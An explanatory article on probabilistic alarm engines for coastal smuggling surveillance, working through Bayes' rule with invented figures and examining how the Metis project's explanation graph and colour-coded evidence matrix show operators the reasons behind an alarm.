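# Showing operators why a probabilistic reasoning engine raised an alarm

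## How a probabilistic engine raises an alarm, and why operators ask for its reasons

A probabilistic reasoning engine is software that computes the probability of a hypothesis, such as "this vessel is smuggling" or "this patient has sepsis", from evidence that may be incomplete, contradictory or wrong. Engineers have built such engines to monitor ships, aircraft, patients, chemical plants and card payments. When the probability of a hypothesis passes a set level, called the alarm threshold, the engine raises an alarm and a person, called the operator, has to decide what to do about it. Operators typically know ships or patients very well but have little training in probability.

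An operator who sees only a probability of 0.50 beside an alarm can either act on it or ignore it. Since the early medical expert systems, researchers have looked for ways to show the reasons as well. Following one alarm from start to finish shows why this is hard.

### From evidence to alarm

A coastguard might use a probabilistic engine to monitor vessels for smuggling. The figures here are illustrative. Before receiving evidence about a particular vessel, the engine assigns smuggling a prior probability of 0.001, or one passage in a thousand. Then two reports arrive. The vessel's radio position signal went silent for some hours, and a radar station detected the vessel alongside another in open water.

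The weight of a report is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose 60 in 100 smuggling vessels go silent during a passage, compared with 3 in 100 honest ones. The signal gap has a likelihood ratio of 20. Suppose also 50 in 100 smuggling vessels meet another vessel at sea, compared with 1 in 100 honest ones. The meeting has a likelihood ratio of 50.

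Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it reads P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where P(H | E) is the posterior probability, the probability of H once E is known. The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 20 and then by 50 gives 1,000 to 999, which is a posterior probability of about 0.50. Multiplying the two ratios is legitimate only if the reports are independent given the hypothesis. Among smugglers, the silent ones must be no more likely than the others to meet someone at sea, and the same must hold among honest vessels. (Real smugglers may well break this assumption, since a crew might switch the transmitter off precisely because of the meeting. The model would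 then have to include that link.)

Counting gives the same answer. Of a million passages, 1,000 are by smugglers. Of these, 500 involve a meeting at sea, and 300 of those also involve a gap. The other 999,000 passages are honest. Of these, 9,990 involve a meeting, and about 300 of those also involve a gap. So about 600 passages match the evidence, and about half of them are by smugglers.

Whether 0.50 is high enough for an alarm depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Write p for the posterior probability, F for the cost of a false alarm (a patrol boat sent after an honest vessel) and M for the cost of a miss (a cargo that gets ashore). Raising the alarm costs (1 − p) × F on average, because it is a mistake only when the vessel is honest. Staying silent costs p × M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

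p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, F is 1, M is 4 and the threshold is 0.2. At a posterior of 0.50, the expected loss is 0.5 for raising the alarm and 2 for staying silent, so the engine raises the alarm. The derivation assigns no loss to correct decisions and leaves out the operator's time. If the engine flags fifty vessels in a night, a crew that can chase ten can't follow up on them all, even if every alarm meets the threshold.

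Now suppose the operator remembers that the vessel was crossing a stretch of water known to have no receiver coverage. Every vessel goes silent there, honest or not, so the probability of a gap is 1 either way. The likelihood ratio of the gap is therefore 1 instead of 20, and only the meeting still counts as evidence. The posterior odds become 50 to 999, so the probability falls to about 0.048 and the alarm should not sound.

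| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Posterior probability | Alarm at a threshold of 0.2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.001 | No |
| Signal gap | 20 | 0.020 | No |
| Meeting at sea | 50 | 0.048 | No |
| Gap and meeting | 1,000 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Gap and meeting, vessel in a coverage hole | 50 | 0.048 | No |

Statisticians call this explaining away. When an observed effect has two possible causes, confirming one lowers the probability of the other. In this model, the coverage hole and smuggling are unrelated until the gap in the vessel's signal is recorded, so an operator who hadn't heard about the gap would learn nothing about smuggling from the coverage map.

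The table also shows that a bar chart of each report's contribution in percentage points would depend on the order in which the designer adds the reports. Adding the signal gap first raises the probability of the alarm condition from 0.001 to 0.020, about two percentage points. Adding it after the meeting raises the probability from 0.048 to 0.50, about 45 points, although the likelihood ratio is 20 both times.

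### The Bayesian network, and why its arithmetic is hard to follow

A standard way to build an engine that handles explaining away is a Bayesian network. As Lacave and Díez define it in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (2002), it is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are uncertain variables, together with a table for each node. The table holds the probabilities of that node's values given the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing into it. Multiplying the tables together yields the probability of every possible combination of values. The smuggling example needs four variables: smuggling (S), a coverage hole (C), a signal gap (G) and a rendezvous at sea (R). Arrows run from S and C to G, and from S to R, so that

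P(S, C, G, R) = P(S) × P(C) × P(G | S, C) × P(R | S)

Eight numbers fill these tables. Without the graph, four yes-or-no variables would need fifteen.

An operator could inspect all eight. Say an honest vessel in good coverage goes silent with probability 0.01, a smuggler in good coverage does so with probability 0.59, and 2 per cent of traffic is in a coverage hole. Averaged over both kinds of water, the probabilities of silence match the earlier figures of 3 in 100 for honest vessels and 60 in 100 for smugglers. But the 0.50 that set off the alarm is in none of the tables. The engine has to calculate it by working through every combination of the unobserved variables. Per million passages, 289 smugglers and 98 honest vessels in good coverage fit a gap plus a meeting, as do 10 smugglers and 200 honest vessels in a hole. Smugglers therefore make up 299 of the 597. The same counts raise the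 probability of a coverage hole from 0.02 to 0.35, although no report mentioned coverage.

A patient person can follow that, but with thirty unobserved yes-or-no variables there are about a billion combinations. Engines avoid listing them all by using algorithms that group the sums, and the intermediate quantities do not correspond to anything a coastguard officer would recognise. The tables also give the probability of an effect given its causes, while the question is how probable a cause is given its effects. How much one report matters also depends on what else the operator knows, as the coverage hole showed.

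Lacave and Díez say that Bayesian networks are hard to explain because they are normative, meaning that they follow the rules of probability and don't try to imitate human reasoning. They contrast them with MYCIN, a medical program built from if-then rules, which they describe as the first artificial intelligence program able to explain its reasoning. A doctor could ask MYCIN how it had reached a conclusion and see the rules it had applied. A Bayesian network has no such list of rules to show. However, MYCIN's way of handling uncertainty turned out to be inconsistent and could lead to wrong results.

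### How people do with such problems unaided

People are bad at this kind of calculation. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (Cui, Lo and Liu, 2023), a literature review, cites earlier work in which only 4 to 24 per cent of students solved Bayesian problems correctly. A common error is base-rate neglect, or leaving out the prior. An operator who made this error in the smuggling case would see evidence favouring smuggling by 1,000 to 1 and treat the vessel as a near-certain smuggler, when the odds are even.

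People reason better with counts such as "9 of those 10 tests are positive", which psychologists call natural frequencies, than with probabilities such as "90%". In one comparison reported in the review, on problems without pictures, 26 per cent of inferences were correct with natural frequencies and 2 per cent with probabilities. With pictures, the figures were 51 and 6 per cent, so the pictures alone did little and most of the gain came from the change of numbers. Physicians who estimated what a positive result meant for four diagnostic tests were right 46 per cent of the time with frequencies and 10 per cent with probabilities.

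Among the pictures, icon arrays (grids with one small symbol per case) often worked best, perhaps because people can count the symbols. But the results are mixed. In one experiment that Cui and colleagues describe, 20 per cent of participants solved a standard problem about mammograms, and visual aids did not significantly improve performance, even though 89 per cent of participants claimed to have used them. Some found the graphics confusing and went back to the text. Others doubted that the graphics were credible. In another study, pictures seemed to hinder people with low spatial ability. Letting people manipulate the display helped in some experiments and hurt in others.

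These findings apply less to an operator at a console than they first seem to. The experiments used textbook problems in which participants receive every number and have to calculate one more. In the coastguard's case, the engine has already done the calculation, and the operator has to judge whether the inputs and the model fit this particular vessel. The experiments are good evidence that operators cannot redo the calculation in their heads, or tell from the result alone that something is wrong with a prior. They don't show whether operators judge well which reports to believe, or whether a picture that helps with one disease and one test would still help with forty variables.

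### What showing the reasons might achieve

Engineers call a system a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. *Rationale Visualization for Decision Support*, by Scheepens, Michels and colleagues, applies the term to automated reasoning in general and proposes showing maritime operators a graph of the hypotheses behind each alarm. It calls trust, an understanding of the situation and acceptance of the results essential to high-cost decisions. Other researchers add error detection, and accountability is a further reason to show operators the reasoning. A display can provide one of these benefits without the others.

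Operators need to understand the situation mostly so they can decide what to do next. Two smuggling alarms might both have a probability of 0.50, but one based on a meeting at sea means there is a second vessel to find soon, while one based on odd ownership papers can wait until the ship docks.

The argument that explanations make people more willing to accept a system's advice goes back to MYCIN. Lacave and Díez cite an experiment from that project which showed that physicians were very reluctant to take a machine's advice when they did not understand how the machine had reached it. Acceptance matters because a system that everyone ignores is useless, but it is a poor goal on its own. An explanation that makes operators accept every alarm more readily also makes them accept the false ones, and a designer who measures only acceptance will count that as a success.

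Operators need justified trust, which means believing the alarms that are right and doubting the ones that are wrong. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, gives some idea of how people decide whether to trust a system when they have no track record to consult. She showed more than 450 people from over 30 countries eight pairs of fictitious systems, asked which of each pair they would trust more and why, and sorted about 3,000 written answers into four lines of reasoning. One, the "black box rationale", is that people should not trust what they cannot question and explain. Respondents who reasoned this way trusted a system more if experts in the field would check its output. Others held that no system performs as well as a human, that anything labelled AI calls for caution, or that some problems are too messy for computers.

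A good deal of this trust rested on mistakes. One respondent expected a product to be more accurate because it did not use neural networks. In fact it did, but the description called them "weighted networks". Inie surveyed members of the public about imaginary products they knew only from pitches of under 80 words, so their situation was very different from that of someone who has worked with an alarm system for years. She also mostly does not count how many people reasoned in each way. The survey supports the claim that some people want explanations, but it cannot show that explanations make their trust more accurate. The neural-network answer suggests that a description can easily change people's trust for no good reason.

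The most concrete evidence in favour of explanations is that they help people find errors. Lacave and Díez point out that an engine can reach a correct answer by an incorrect argument, which a test of answers alone will miss. They report that developers used an explanation tool called Elvira to debug HEPAR-II, a medical Bayesian network. Scheepens and colleagues used their own display to find several previously unnoticed errors in their maritime model. These tools helped the people building the engines, but an operator on shift might not catch such errors.

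An operator might, though, because model errors are often errors about the domain. The smuggling network above has no arrow from smuggling to the coverage hole, which amounts to assuming that smugglers and honest vessels are equally likely to sail through the hole. A coastguard officer would probably object that smugglers know where it is. If they were five times as likely as honest vessels to go there, being in the hole would have a likelihood ratio of 5, and the posterior would rise from 0.048 back to 0.20, right at the threshold. The objection depends on knowledge of smuggling rather than statistics, and an officer who saw only the final probability would have no reason to raise it.

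An officer who boards a vessel may also have to justify it afterwards to the owner, a superior or a court, and "the computer gave 0.50" is a weak justification. If the boarding was a mistake, investigators will want to know whether a bad report, a bad model or a bad decision caused it.

The European Union's AI Act covers part of this by imposing transparency duties on "high-risk" systems, with the stated aim of addressing concerns about opacity and complexity (*Recital 72*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must design these systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the expected accuracy and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. *Article 14*, in the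 same text, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on a machine too readily), override the system and stop it. As of October 2026 neither duty applies yet. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt, according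 to the European Commission.

### The case for testing instead

Neither article explicitly requires reasons for each alarm, and Article 13 requires accuracy figures as well as interpretable output. One can argue that the accuracy figures are what matters, and that a well-tested system needs validation more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out its mechanism, and they were right to, because it worked. Operators could come to trust an alarm engine in the same way. If all the vessels with a posterior near 0.50 were boarded and about half were smuggling, the number would be sound, and an operator who knew this could act on it without looking at a graph. Explanations also carry a risk, because a tidy diagram can make a wrong alarm more convincing and so increase overreliance. In some tests, including card-fraud review, explanations have failed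 to help.

This argument is strong where outcomes are plentiful and recorded, but it applies poorly to smuggling. With one smuggler per thousand passages, a coastguard would have to board an enormous number of vessels to find out how many smugglers the engine misses. In practice, it boards the vessels the engine flags and learns little about the rest.

Even a perfect validation result leaves a gap when the operator knows something the engine does not, and here the two sides really disagree. Suppose the eight numbers in the network are all correct but the engine has no access to the coverage map. It raises 597 alarms per million passages, and 299 of them are smugglers, so the 0.50 it reports is accurate. An operator who sees only that number sends a boat every time, including to 298 false alarms. An operator who sees "signal gap, meeting at sea" can check the map and dismiss the 210 alarms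 from inside the coverage hole, which spares 200 honest vessels but lets 10 smugglers through. If each missed smuggler counts as four false alarms, the total loss falls from 298 to 138, made up of 98 for the remaining false alarms and 40 for the misses. A validation study of the engine would not reveal this difference. If the engineers load the coverage map into the engine, it will hold back those 210 alarms itself, and seeing the reasons will no longer help the operator with this decision.

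## Coastal surveillance: turning the probability model into a diagram of reasons

The Dutch research project Metis built a system close to the coastguard system in the smuggling example. Its engine computes the probability that a vessel is smuggling, and a diagram shows the operator the reasons. According to TU Delft, one of the universities involved, Metis ran from 2012 to 2015 within COMMIT, a Dutch computing research programme. TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, was responsible for the project, and Thales Nederland, the Dutch branch of the defence electronics company, was the main industrial partner.

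### What Metis monitored

Metis monitored vessels in national coastal waters to help prevent collisions and environmental hazards and to detect malicious intent such as smuggling (Novák and Witteveen 2015, *Context-aware reconfiguration of large-scale surveillance systems*). In the prototype scenario, it had to identify suspected smugglers while they were still approaching port. *Reconfiguration of Large-Scale Surveillance Systems*, also by Novák and Witteveen, lists cameras, satellites and human patrols as typical sources, along with software that queries public and proprietary databases and the web. Language-processing software extracted information from text. A proof of concept ran as a plugin in Tacticos, the industrial partner's command-and-control platform (Velikova, Novák and colleagues 2014, *An Integrated Reconfigurable System for Maritime Situational Awareness*).

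None of these sources is fully reliable. The radio position signal that went silent in the smuggling example comes from the automatic identification system, which broadcasts a vessel's name, type and position. People enter the name and type by hand. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a paper on disguised uncrewed boats, describes both as unreliable in practice and cites earlier studies that documented falsification. Small craft don't have to carry a transponder, so small boats on lawful business often send no signal. Radar tracks a vessel but can't identify its type.

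A ship's satellite link has limited bandwidth, commercial databases charge for access, and using a drone or an imaging satellite is a serious operational burden. Novák and Witteveen therefore designed an algorithm that chooses which sources and processing components to run. It works through the components layer by layer, keeps the conclusions that nothing contradicts, and stops once it has answered the question or a conflict has made an answer impossible. Two components that assign different values to the same variable, such as "tanker" and "cargo ship", count as attacking each other. The algorithm treats conflict much more cautiously than the probabilistic engine, which can weigh both reports and give each ship type a probability.

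The selection affects how to interpret the reasons behind an alarm. If no database entry supports a suspicion, the database may have nothing on the vessel, or the system may never have queried it.

### An engine for a changing number of vessels

The Bayesian network in the smuggling example had four variables and described one vessel. The number of vessels in a coastguard's waters changes every hour, the number of reports varies from vessel to vessel, and some relevant facts involve two vessels at once. An engineer can't draw the network in advance because its variables depend on which vessels are present.

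Michels, Velikova and colleagues (2014), in *A decision support model for uncertainty reasoning in safety and security tasks*, addressed this with first-order probabilistic logic. "First-order" is a term from logic for a language that can make statements about all objects of some kind without naming them. Instead of a table for one particular vessel, the engineer writes a rule with placeholders. Two invented rules for smuggling might be:

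- For every vessel v, the prior probability that v is smuggling is 0.001.
- For every pair of vessels v and w, the probability that they meet at sea tonight is 0.05 if both are smuggling and 0.0001 otherwise.

When vessels arrive, the engine substitutes them for v and w, which produces a set of ordinary variables with probability tables. If each vessel has three variables (smuggling, coverage hole, signal gap) and each pair has one (meeting), ten vessels produce 30 single-vessel variables and 45 pair variables, 75 in all. An eleventh vessel adds 13 more, and nobody has to edit the model. With 200 vessels there are 20,500 variables, but the rules still contain only eight numbers, and the engine only needs the variables relevant to the question.

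The pair rule also lets evidence about one vessel change the probability for another. Suppose vessels A and B met tonight, and there are no other reports about either. The meeting alone raises the probability that A is smuggling only from 0.001 to about 0.0015, because pairs of smugglers are rare and most meetings are innocent. Then a patrol boards B and finds contraband. Given that B is a smuggler, the probability that A is also a smuggler and the two met is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, while the probability that A is honest and they met by coincidence is 0.999 × 0.0001 = 0.0000999. The first is a third of the total, so the probability that A is smuggling rises to 0.33 with no new report about A. A separate four-variable network for each vessel could not produce this result.

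As with vessels, one rule can cover any number of reports. For example, a single rule about how often a camera gets a ship's type right applies to every camera report. The Metis engine also reasoned about identity, including whether a vessel's claimed identity was true.

Michels and colleagues tested the model on simulated and real vessel data and report that it could draw conclusions about vessels from uncertain information. They call the language very powerful for handling changing amounts of information and objects, and describe the engine as one of the few real-world applications of probabilistic logic that they know of. The tests are good evidence that the approach runs on real reports, which was not obvious because inference in such models can require a great deal of computation. They are weaker evidence that the alarms are correct, which someone would have to check by boarding vessels.

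*Ontologies for Probabilistic Situation Assessment in the Maritime Domain* (2013) describes a method that records experts' knowledge of suspicious situations as an ontology (a formal list of concepts and the relations between them) and then converts it into a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats its variables at each time step. It argues that machine-learning methods often leave out the knowledge of the person who has to decide. A model that experts helped to write may already contain hypotheses that a coastguard officer would recognise, which would make its reasoning easier to explain.

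### The explanation graph

The network that such rules produce is still too complicated to show an operator, so Scheepens and colleagues extract a simplified diagram from it, called the explanation graph. A later journal version, *Rationale Visualization for Safety and Security* (Scheepens, Michels and colleagues, 2015), presents the method for monitoring people and transactions as well as vessels, and includes an evaluation by two groups of experts. The details below come from the earlier poster.

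An explanation graph is a directed acyclic graph, so following its arrows never leads back to the starting node. Each node is a hypothesis, and an arrow from one hypothesis to another means that the first supports the second. All paths lead to a single root, the main hypothesis that set off the alarm, such as "the vessel is involved in smuggling". Each node has a short label, a prior probability and a posterior probability. Each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1 for the influence of the first hypothesis on the second, and this weight can change as reports come in.

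Arrows in an explanation graph often run the opposite way from those in a Bayesian network. The smuggling network had an arrow from smuggling to the meeting at sea, because smuggling causes meetings, but an explanation graph reverses it, because the meeting is a reason to suspect smuggling. An officer giving the argument aloud would also go from the meeting to smuggling.

A graph that covers every way a vessel might be smuggling contains many hypotheses irrelevant to the vessel on the screen. Scheepens and colleagues use a pruning rule to fade these into the background. A hypothesis stays visible if, on at least one path from it to the root, every arrow's weight, ignoring its sign, is at least a small threshold ε. Otherwise, it fades.

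An invented graph of five hypotheses shows how this works. The root is "smuggling", ε is 0.1 and the arrows are these:

| From | To | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Met another vessel at sea | Smuggling | 0.60 |
| Hid its position | Met another vessel at sea | 0.40 |
| Hid its position | Smuggling | 0.08 |
| Suspicious owner | Smuggling | 0.05 |
| Inconsistent papers | Suspicious owner | 0.90 |

The meeting stays because its arrow to the root is strong. "Hid its position" has a direct arrow of only 0.08, but it stays because it also has a path through the meeting, with weights of 0.40 and 0.60. "Suspicious owner" fades, and so does "Inconsistent papers". The papers have the strongest arrow in the graph, but their only path to the root runs through the weak link of 0.05. That seems right, because the papers are excellent evidence about the owner, but in this case the owner is hardly a reason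 to suspect smuggling.

However, the rule applies to each arrow separately and does not account for how influence shrinks along a path. If weights multiply, a chain of three arrows of 0.2 each stays visible with a total influence of 0.008, while a direct arrow of 0.09 fades despite having about eleven times as much influence.

### What a weight might measure

The graph's appearance therefore depends heavily on how the weights are calculated, but the poster gives no formula. It describes a weight only as the influence of one hypothesis on another "based on the dependencies". Several calculations fit that description and produce numbers between −1 and 1, but they can give very different weights.

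One candidate for an arrow's weight is how far the probability falls when that piece of evidence is removed. In the smuggling example, the posterior with both the signal gap and the meeting was 0.50. Without the gap it was 0.048, so the gap gets a weight of about 0.45. Without the meeting it was 0.020, so the meeting gets 0.48. Both arrows are thick, so the operator sees two good reasons for the alarm.

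In a second possible reading, the weight is how much more probable smuggling is with a gap than without one, before any other evidence comes in. That difference is 0.020 minus 0.0004, or about 0.02, and for the meeting it is about 0.05. With ε at 0.1, both hypotheses fade, so the operator gets an alarm with no visible reasons from the same network and the same reports. The word "dynamic" counts against this reading, because weights calculated this way would not change as evidence accumulated.

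Removing one item at a time also fails in some cases. If fourteen independent reports each point only slightly towards smuggling, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they multiply the odds by 292 and raise the probability from 0.001 to 0.23, which is over the alarm threshold of 0.2. Leaving out any one of them lowers it to 0.16, so each gets a weight of about 0.06 and all fourteen fade. Very strong evidence can cause the same problem. If two independent reports each have a likelihood ratio of 100,000, either one alone gives a probability of 0.99, so removing the other changes almost nothing and both fade.

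A designer could catch both failures by testing groups of hypotheses together, or by fading something only if the remaining reasons are enough to put the alarm over its threshold. Either would take more computation than checking single arrows. A simpler precaution is to count the alarms left with hardly any visible reasons and lower ε if there are too many.

### Layout, colour and the tanker in a restricted area

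Scheepens and colleagues draw the hypotheses as boxes and the arrows as curved lines. They lay out the graph with a variant of the Sugiyama method, a standard technique that sorts nodes into layers so that most arrows run in one direction, then orders each layer to reduce crossings. They compute the layout once for the whole graph and keep it fixed. Hypotheses that do not matter for a particular vessel fade but do not move.

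The purpose is to preserve the user's "mental map". An operator who has seen a hundred alarms knows where "restricted area violation" is and can look straight at it. The drawback is that the screen must have room for every hypothesis in the graph, including the many that are faded at any given moment. This is probably a good tradeoff for a graph of a few dozen boxes.

A small indicator on the side of each box shows how far the hypothesis's probability has moved from its prior. It fills with red boxes above its centre line if the probability has risen, or blue boxes below the line if it has fallen. Hypotheses that need more attention also get a thicker border, so colour is not the only cue. Arrows are red for a positive influence and blue for a negative one, and thicker for a larger weight. Thin grey lines connect the hypotheses to the attributes in the evidence matrix, a coloured table of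 the reports. Pointing at a hypothesis highlights every path from it up to the root and down to the evidence.

The poster's worked example begins with an alarm that a vessel is an environmental hazard. The operator sees at once from the graph that the alarm comes from the hypothesis "restricted area violation", and already knows the underlying rule that tankers above 10,000 tons may not go near nature reserves. The evidence matrix shows that all the sources agree on the vessel's relevant attributes, so the operator concludes that the alarm is sound.

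In this example, the diagram reduces the problem to one rule and a few facts, all of which the operator can check. If the engine gives the vessel a 0.95 probability of being a tanker, 0.90 of weighing more than 10,000 tons and 0.99 of being inside the area, and these are independent, the probability that the rule is broken is 0.85. An officer can see without doing that calculation that the vessel's type and weight should be confirmed by radio.

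It is also an easy case, because the only reason for the alarm is a written regulation. A simple if-then rule could have raised it, and a single line of text ("tanker over 10,000 tons in restricted area") could have explained it. Smuggling has no such rule, so an alarm depends on several moderate signs combined. A graph is more useful there than a line of text, but it is also more likely to hide something important. Matching reports may also not be independent evidence, because a web database may have copied a vessel's type from the vessel's own broadcast.

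### Showing the change in probability

Scheepens and colleagues display the difference between the prior and the posterior but neither number itself. They reason that an operator with domain knowledge knows what is normal and needs to see only what deviates from it. This helps when a hypothesis such as "the vessel is heading for a port" has a probability of 0.9 for every vessel in the area. Displaying posteriors would make it the most prominent box on the screen, whereas displaying differences leaves the box blank until the posterior departs from the prior.

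The formula printed in the poster has the sign the wrong way round. It defines the difference as the prior minus the posterior, which for the smuggling alarm gives 0.001 − 0.50, or about −0.5. By the poster's own colour scheme the root of the graph would then be blue, the colour for "no special attention", at the moment the alarm sounds. One could rescue the formula by wording the hypotheses so that a falling probability is the bad sign, as in "the vessel is obeying the rules". But the root in the example is "environmental hazard", and the text refers to its "probability increase". The intended formula is almost certainly

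Δp = posterior − prior

and anyone who builds the display from the printed version will get every colour reversed.

Even with the sign corrected, a bar's length depends on the prior as well as the evidence, as the percentage points did in the smuggling example. The table gives the difference for four hypotheses with different priors, and its last column gives the combined likelihood ratio of the evidence.

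| Prior | Posterior | Difference | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 0.500 | 0.519 | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| 0.048 | 0.500 | 0.45 | 20 |
| 0.900 | 0.994 | 0.09 | 20 |

The first and second hypotheses get the same bar, although there is strong evidence for the first and almost none for the second. On an indicator 100 pixels high, the rise from 0.001 to 0.020 takes up two pixels. An operator would not notice it, and so would not learn that the vessel is now twenty times as suspicious as an ordinary one.

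Whether that is a fault depends on what the operator is using the bar for. For the root it does little harm. Dangerous events are rare, so the prior is close to zero and the difference is almost the same as the posterior, which is the number that decides whether to send a boat. A vessel with a 2 per cent chance of smuggling is probably not worth a boat, and a tiny bar conveys that correctly. (The poster describes the alarm in one place as depending on the posterior and in another as depending on the rise. For rare events these come to the same thing. For a hypothesis with a prior of 0.15 and a posterior of 0.25 they don't: with a threshold of 0.2, the posterior is high enough for an alarm and the rise of 0.10 is not.)

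It is a worse choice for the supporting hypotheses, because there the operator wants to know which evidence led to the alarm. Suppose the engine has raised the probability that the vessel is sailing under a false name from 0.001 to 0.020. The operator could settle the question with one call to a registry, and confirming the false name might change the whole assessment, but the display doesn't show that the call is worth making.

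The obvious alternative is a logarithmic scale, where each bar shows the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds changed. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 then gets a bar of length 1.3, whatever the prior was. A likelihood ratio of 50 gets 1.7, and the two together get 3.0 if the reports are independent, regardless of the order in which they arrive. But a rise from one in a million to one in fifty thousand would look just as serious as a rise from 0.048 to 0.50, and no coastguard should act on the former. Operators would also have to read logarithms. A sensible compromise would be to show the posterior of the root against the alarm threshold, since the decision depends on it, and to use logarithmic bars for the hypotheses underneath.

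### What the diagram leaves out

The explanation graph omits the probability tables and most of the network. It also reduces each relation between two hypotheses to one number, which cannot capture all of the engine's reasoning. For example, the coverage hole cancels the force of the signal gap, so it acts on an arrow rather than on a hypothesis. A graph made of boxes and weighted arrows cannot show this directly.

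A designer can add a harmless explanation to the graph by rewording it as the absence of a suspicious one. For example, the hypothesis "the crew switched the transmitter off" could be supported by "the signal disappeared" and "the vessel was within range of a receiver". In a coverage hole, the hypothesis about range turns blue, and the probability of a deliberate switch-off falls. This works well, but only for the harmless explanations that the designer has thought of. The rewording is necessary because Scheepens and colleagues word every hypothesis so that it either needs attention or supports one that does, which also makes the colours easy to read.

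The graph can also leave out other vessels. In the example of A and B, the probability for A rose to 0.33 because a patrol found contraband on B. A graph about A can show this reason only if it contains a hypothesis such as "met a known smuggler". The graph doesn't show an alarm's history either, so a probability that rose gradually over six hours looks the same as one that jumped a minute ago. Scheepens and colleagues list this history among the features they would like to add.

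They defend the simplification only briefly, assuming that an abstraction is acceptable because the operator is expected to be a domain expert. This assumption holds up well in the tanker example, where the operator supplies the regulation and the reason for it, and the diagram only has to point to them. Operators can use their expertise to fill in what they know about ships, but it doesn't tell them what the engine has already taken into account.

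Suppose the engine does have the coverage map, and a vessel in a coverage hole has gone silent and met another vessel. A third report, with a likelihood ratio of 20, links the owner to earlier smuggling. The engine correctly ignores the gap, multiplies the prior odds by 50 and by 20, and raises an alarm at 0.50. An experienced officer sees the alarm, remembers that everyone goes silent in that stretch of water, and discounts the alarm for it. Dividing the odds by 20 lowers the probability to 0.048, and the officer lets the vessel go. The officer was right about the coverage, but the engine had already corrected for it, and the second correction led the officer to dismiss a good alarm. If the weights come from removing evidence, the gap has a weight of zero here and its box fades, so an officer who understands what fading means might notice. A blue box reading "within range of a receiver"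 would be much harder to miss, but it would have to stay visible when the gap fades.

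## Coastal surveillance: showing where reports conflict, and what experts made of it

The explanation graph shows an officer which hypotheses led to an alarm, but those hypotheses depend on reports that may be wrong. "Tanker in a restricted area" is a good reason to send a boat only if the vessel really is a tanker. Scheepens and colleagues therefore put the evidence matrix next to the graph to show where the reports about a vessel agree and where they conflict.

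### Why reports about a ship conflict

Some conflicts come from fraud. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has identified 587 vessels flying false flags, according to Schuler (2026), in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*. Transponder data are no safer. Analysts at Pole Star Defense, a maritime intelligence company, examined 102,075 vessels and counted 280,123 incidents of false broadcasts, as reported in ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts*. In 195,200 of these the vessel broadcast a fixed false position, and in 74,313 it broadcast an invalid or implausible identity number. (The analysts were arguing that the US Coast Guard should use more commercial intelligence, so their company has an interest in the problem looking large.)

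Other conflicts are innocent, or at least ambiguous. MIR Online's *Seen But Not Stopped* follows the crude oil tanker Monique, which the United States sanctioned in December 2025 and which has also sailed as Tokio, Phuke, Phuket and Elysia. A database not updated since the last name change would contradict the transponder even if nobody was lying that day. In March 2026 the Monique's transponder gave a course of 271° while the bow pointed to 8°. The article calls this a common sign of falsified data, and it may be right, but a ship at anchor can produce the same mismatch because it swings with the wind and current while hardly moving.

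The engine can weigh conflicting reports, but it can't account for the fact that the patrol crew who reported the ship's type saw it through fog, or that a certain database is always a year behind. An officer may know both, but can use that knowledge only if the display shows which source reported what.

### The colouring rule

In the evidence matrix, each column is an observation, meaning one report from one source. Each row is an attribute, such as the ship's name, type or flag. Scheepens and colleagues argue that a table of text labels would be too slow to scan for conflicts. They also rule out a fixed colour for each value, because the attributes range from names to categories to continuous measurements. They colour the cells by four requirements instead:

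- The whole table uses as few colours as possible.
- Two cells in the same row have the same colour if and only if they have the same value.
- A cell with no value has no colour.
- Each column uses as few colours as possible.

The number of colours needed, k, equals the largest number of distinct values in any row. Under the second requirement, a row with three distinct values needs three colours, but the requirement applies only within a row, so every row can reuse the same k colours.

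Suppose four sources report on an invented ship, the Halcyon. They agree on the name but give two different types and three different flags, so k is 3.

| Attribute | Transponder | Ship database | Patrol boat | Web page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Halcyon (green) | Halcyon (green) | Halcyon (green) | Halcyon (green) |
| Type | Cargo ship (green) | Tanker (orange) | Tanker (orange) | Cargo ship (green) |
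| Flag | Malta (green) | Panama (orange) | Liberia (purple) | Malta (green) |

An officer can see without reading any text that the reports agree on the ship's name, split two against two on its type, and give three different flags. If a fifth report called the ship a fishing boat, it would add a third type, but k would stay at 3. If it gave a fourth flag instead, k would rise to 4.

A colour has meaning only within its row. Green stands for "Halcyon" in the first row, "cargo ship" in the second and "Malta" in the third. Scheepens and colleagues separate the rows with black lines and the columns with fainter grey ones to discourage people from reading the colours downwards. The fourth requirement serves the same purpose, because fewer colours in a column reduce clutter and make differences along a row easier to see.

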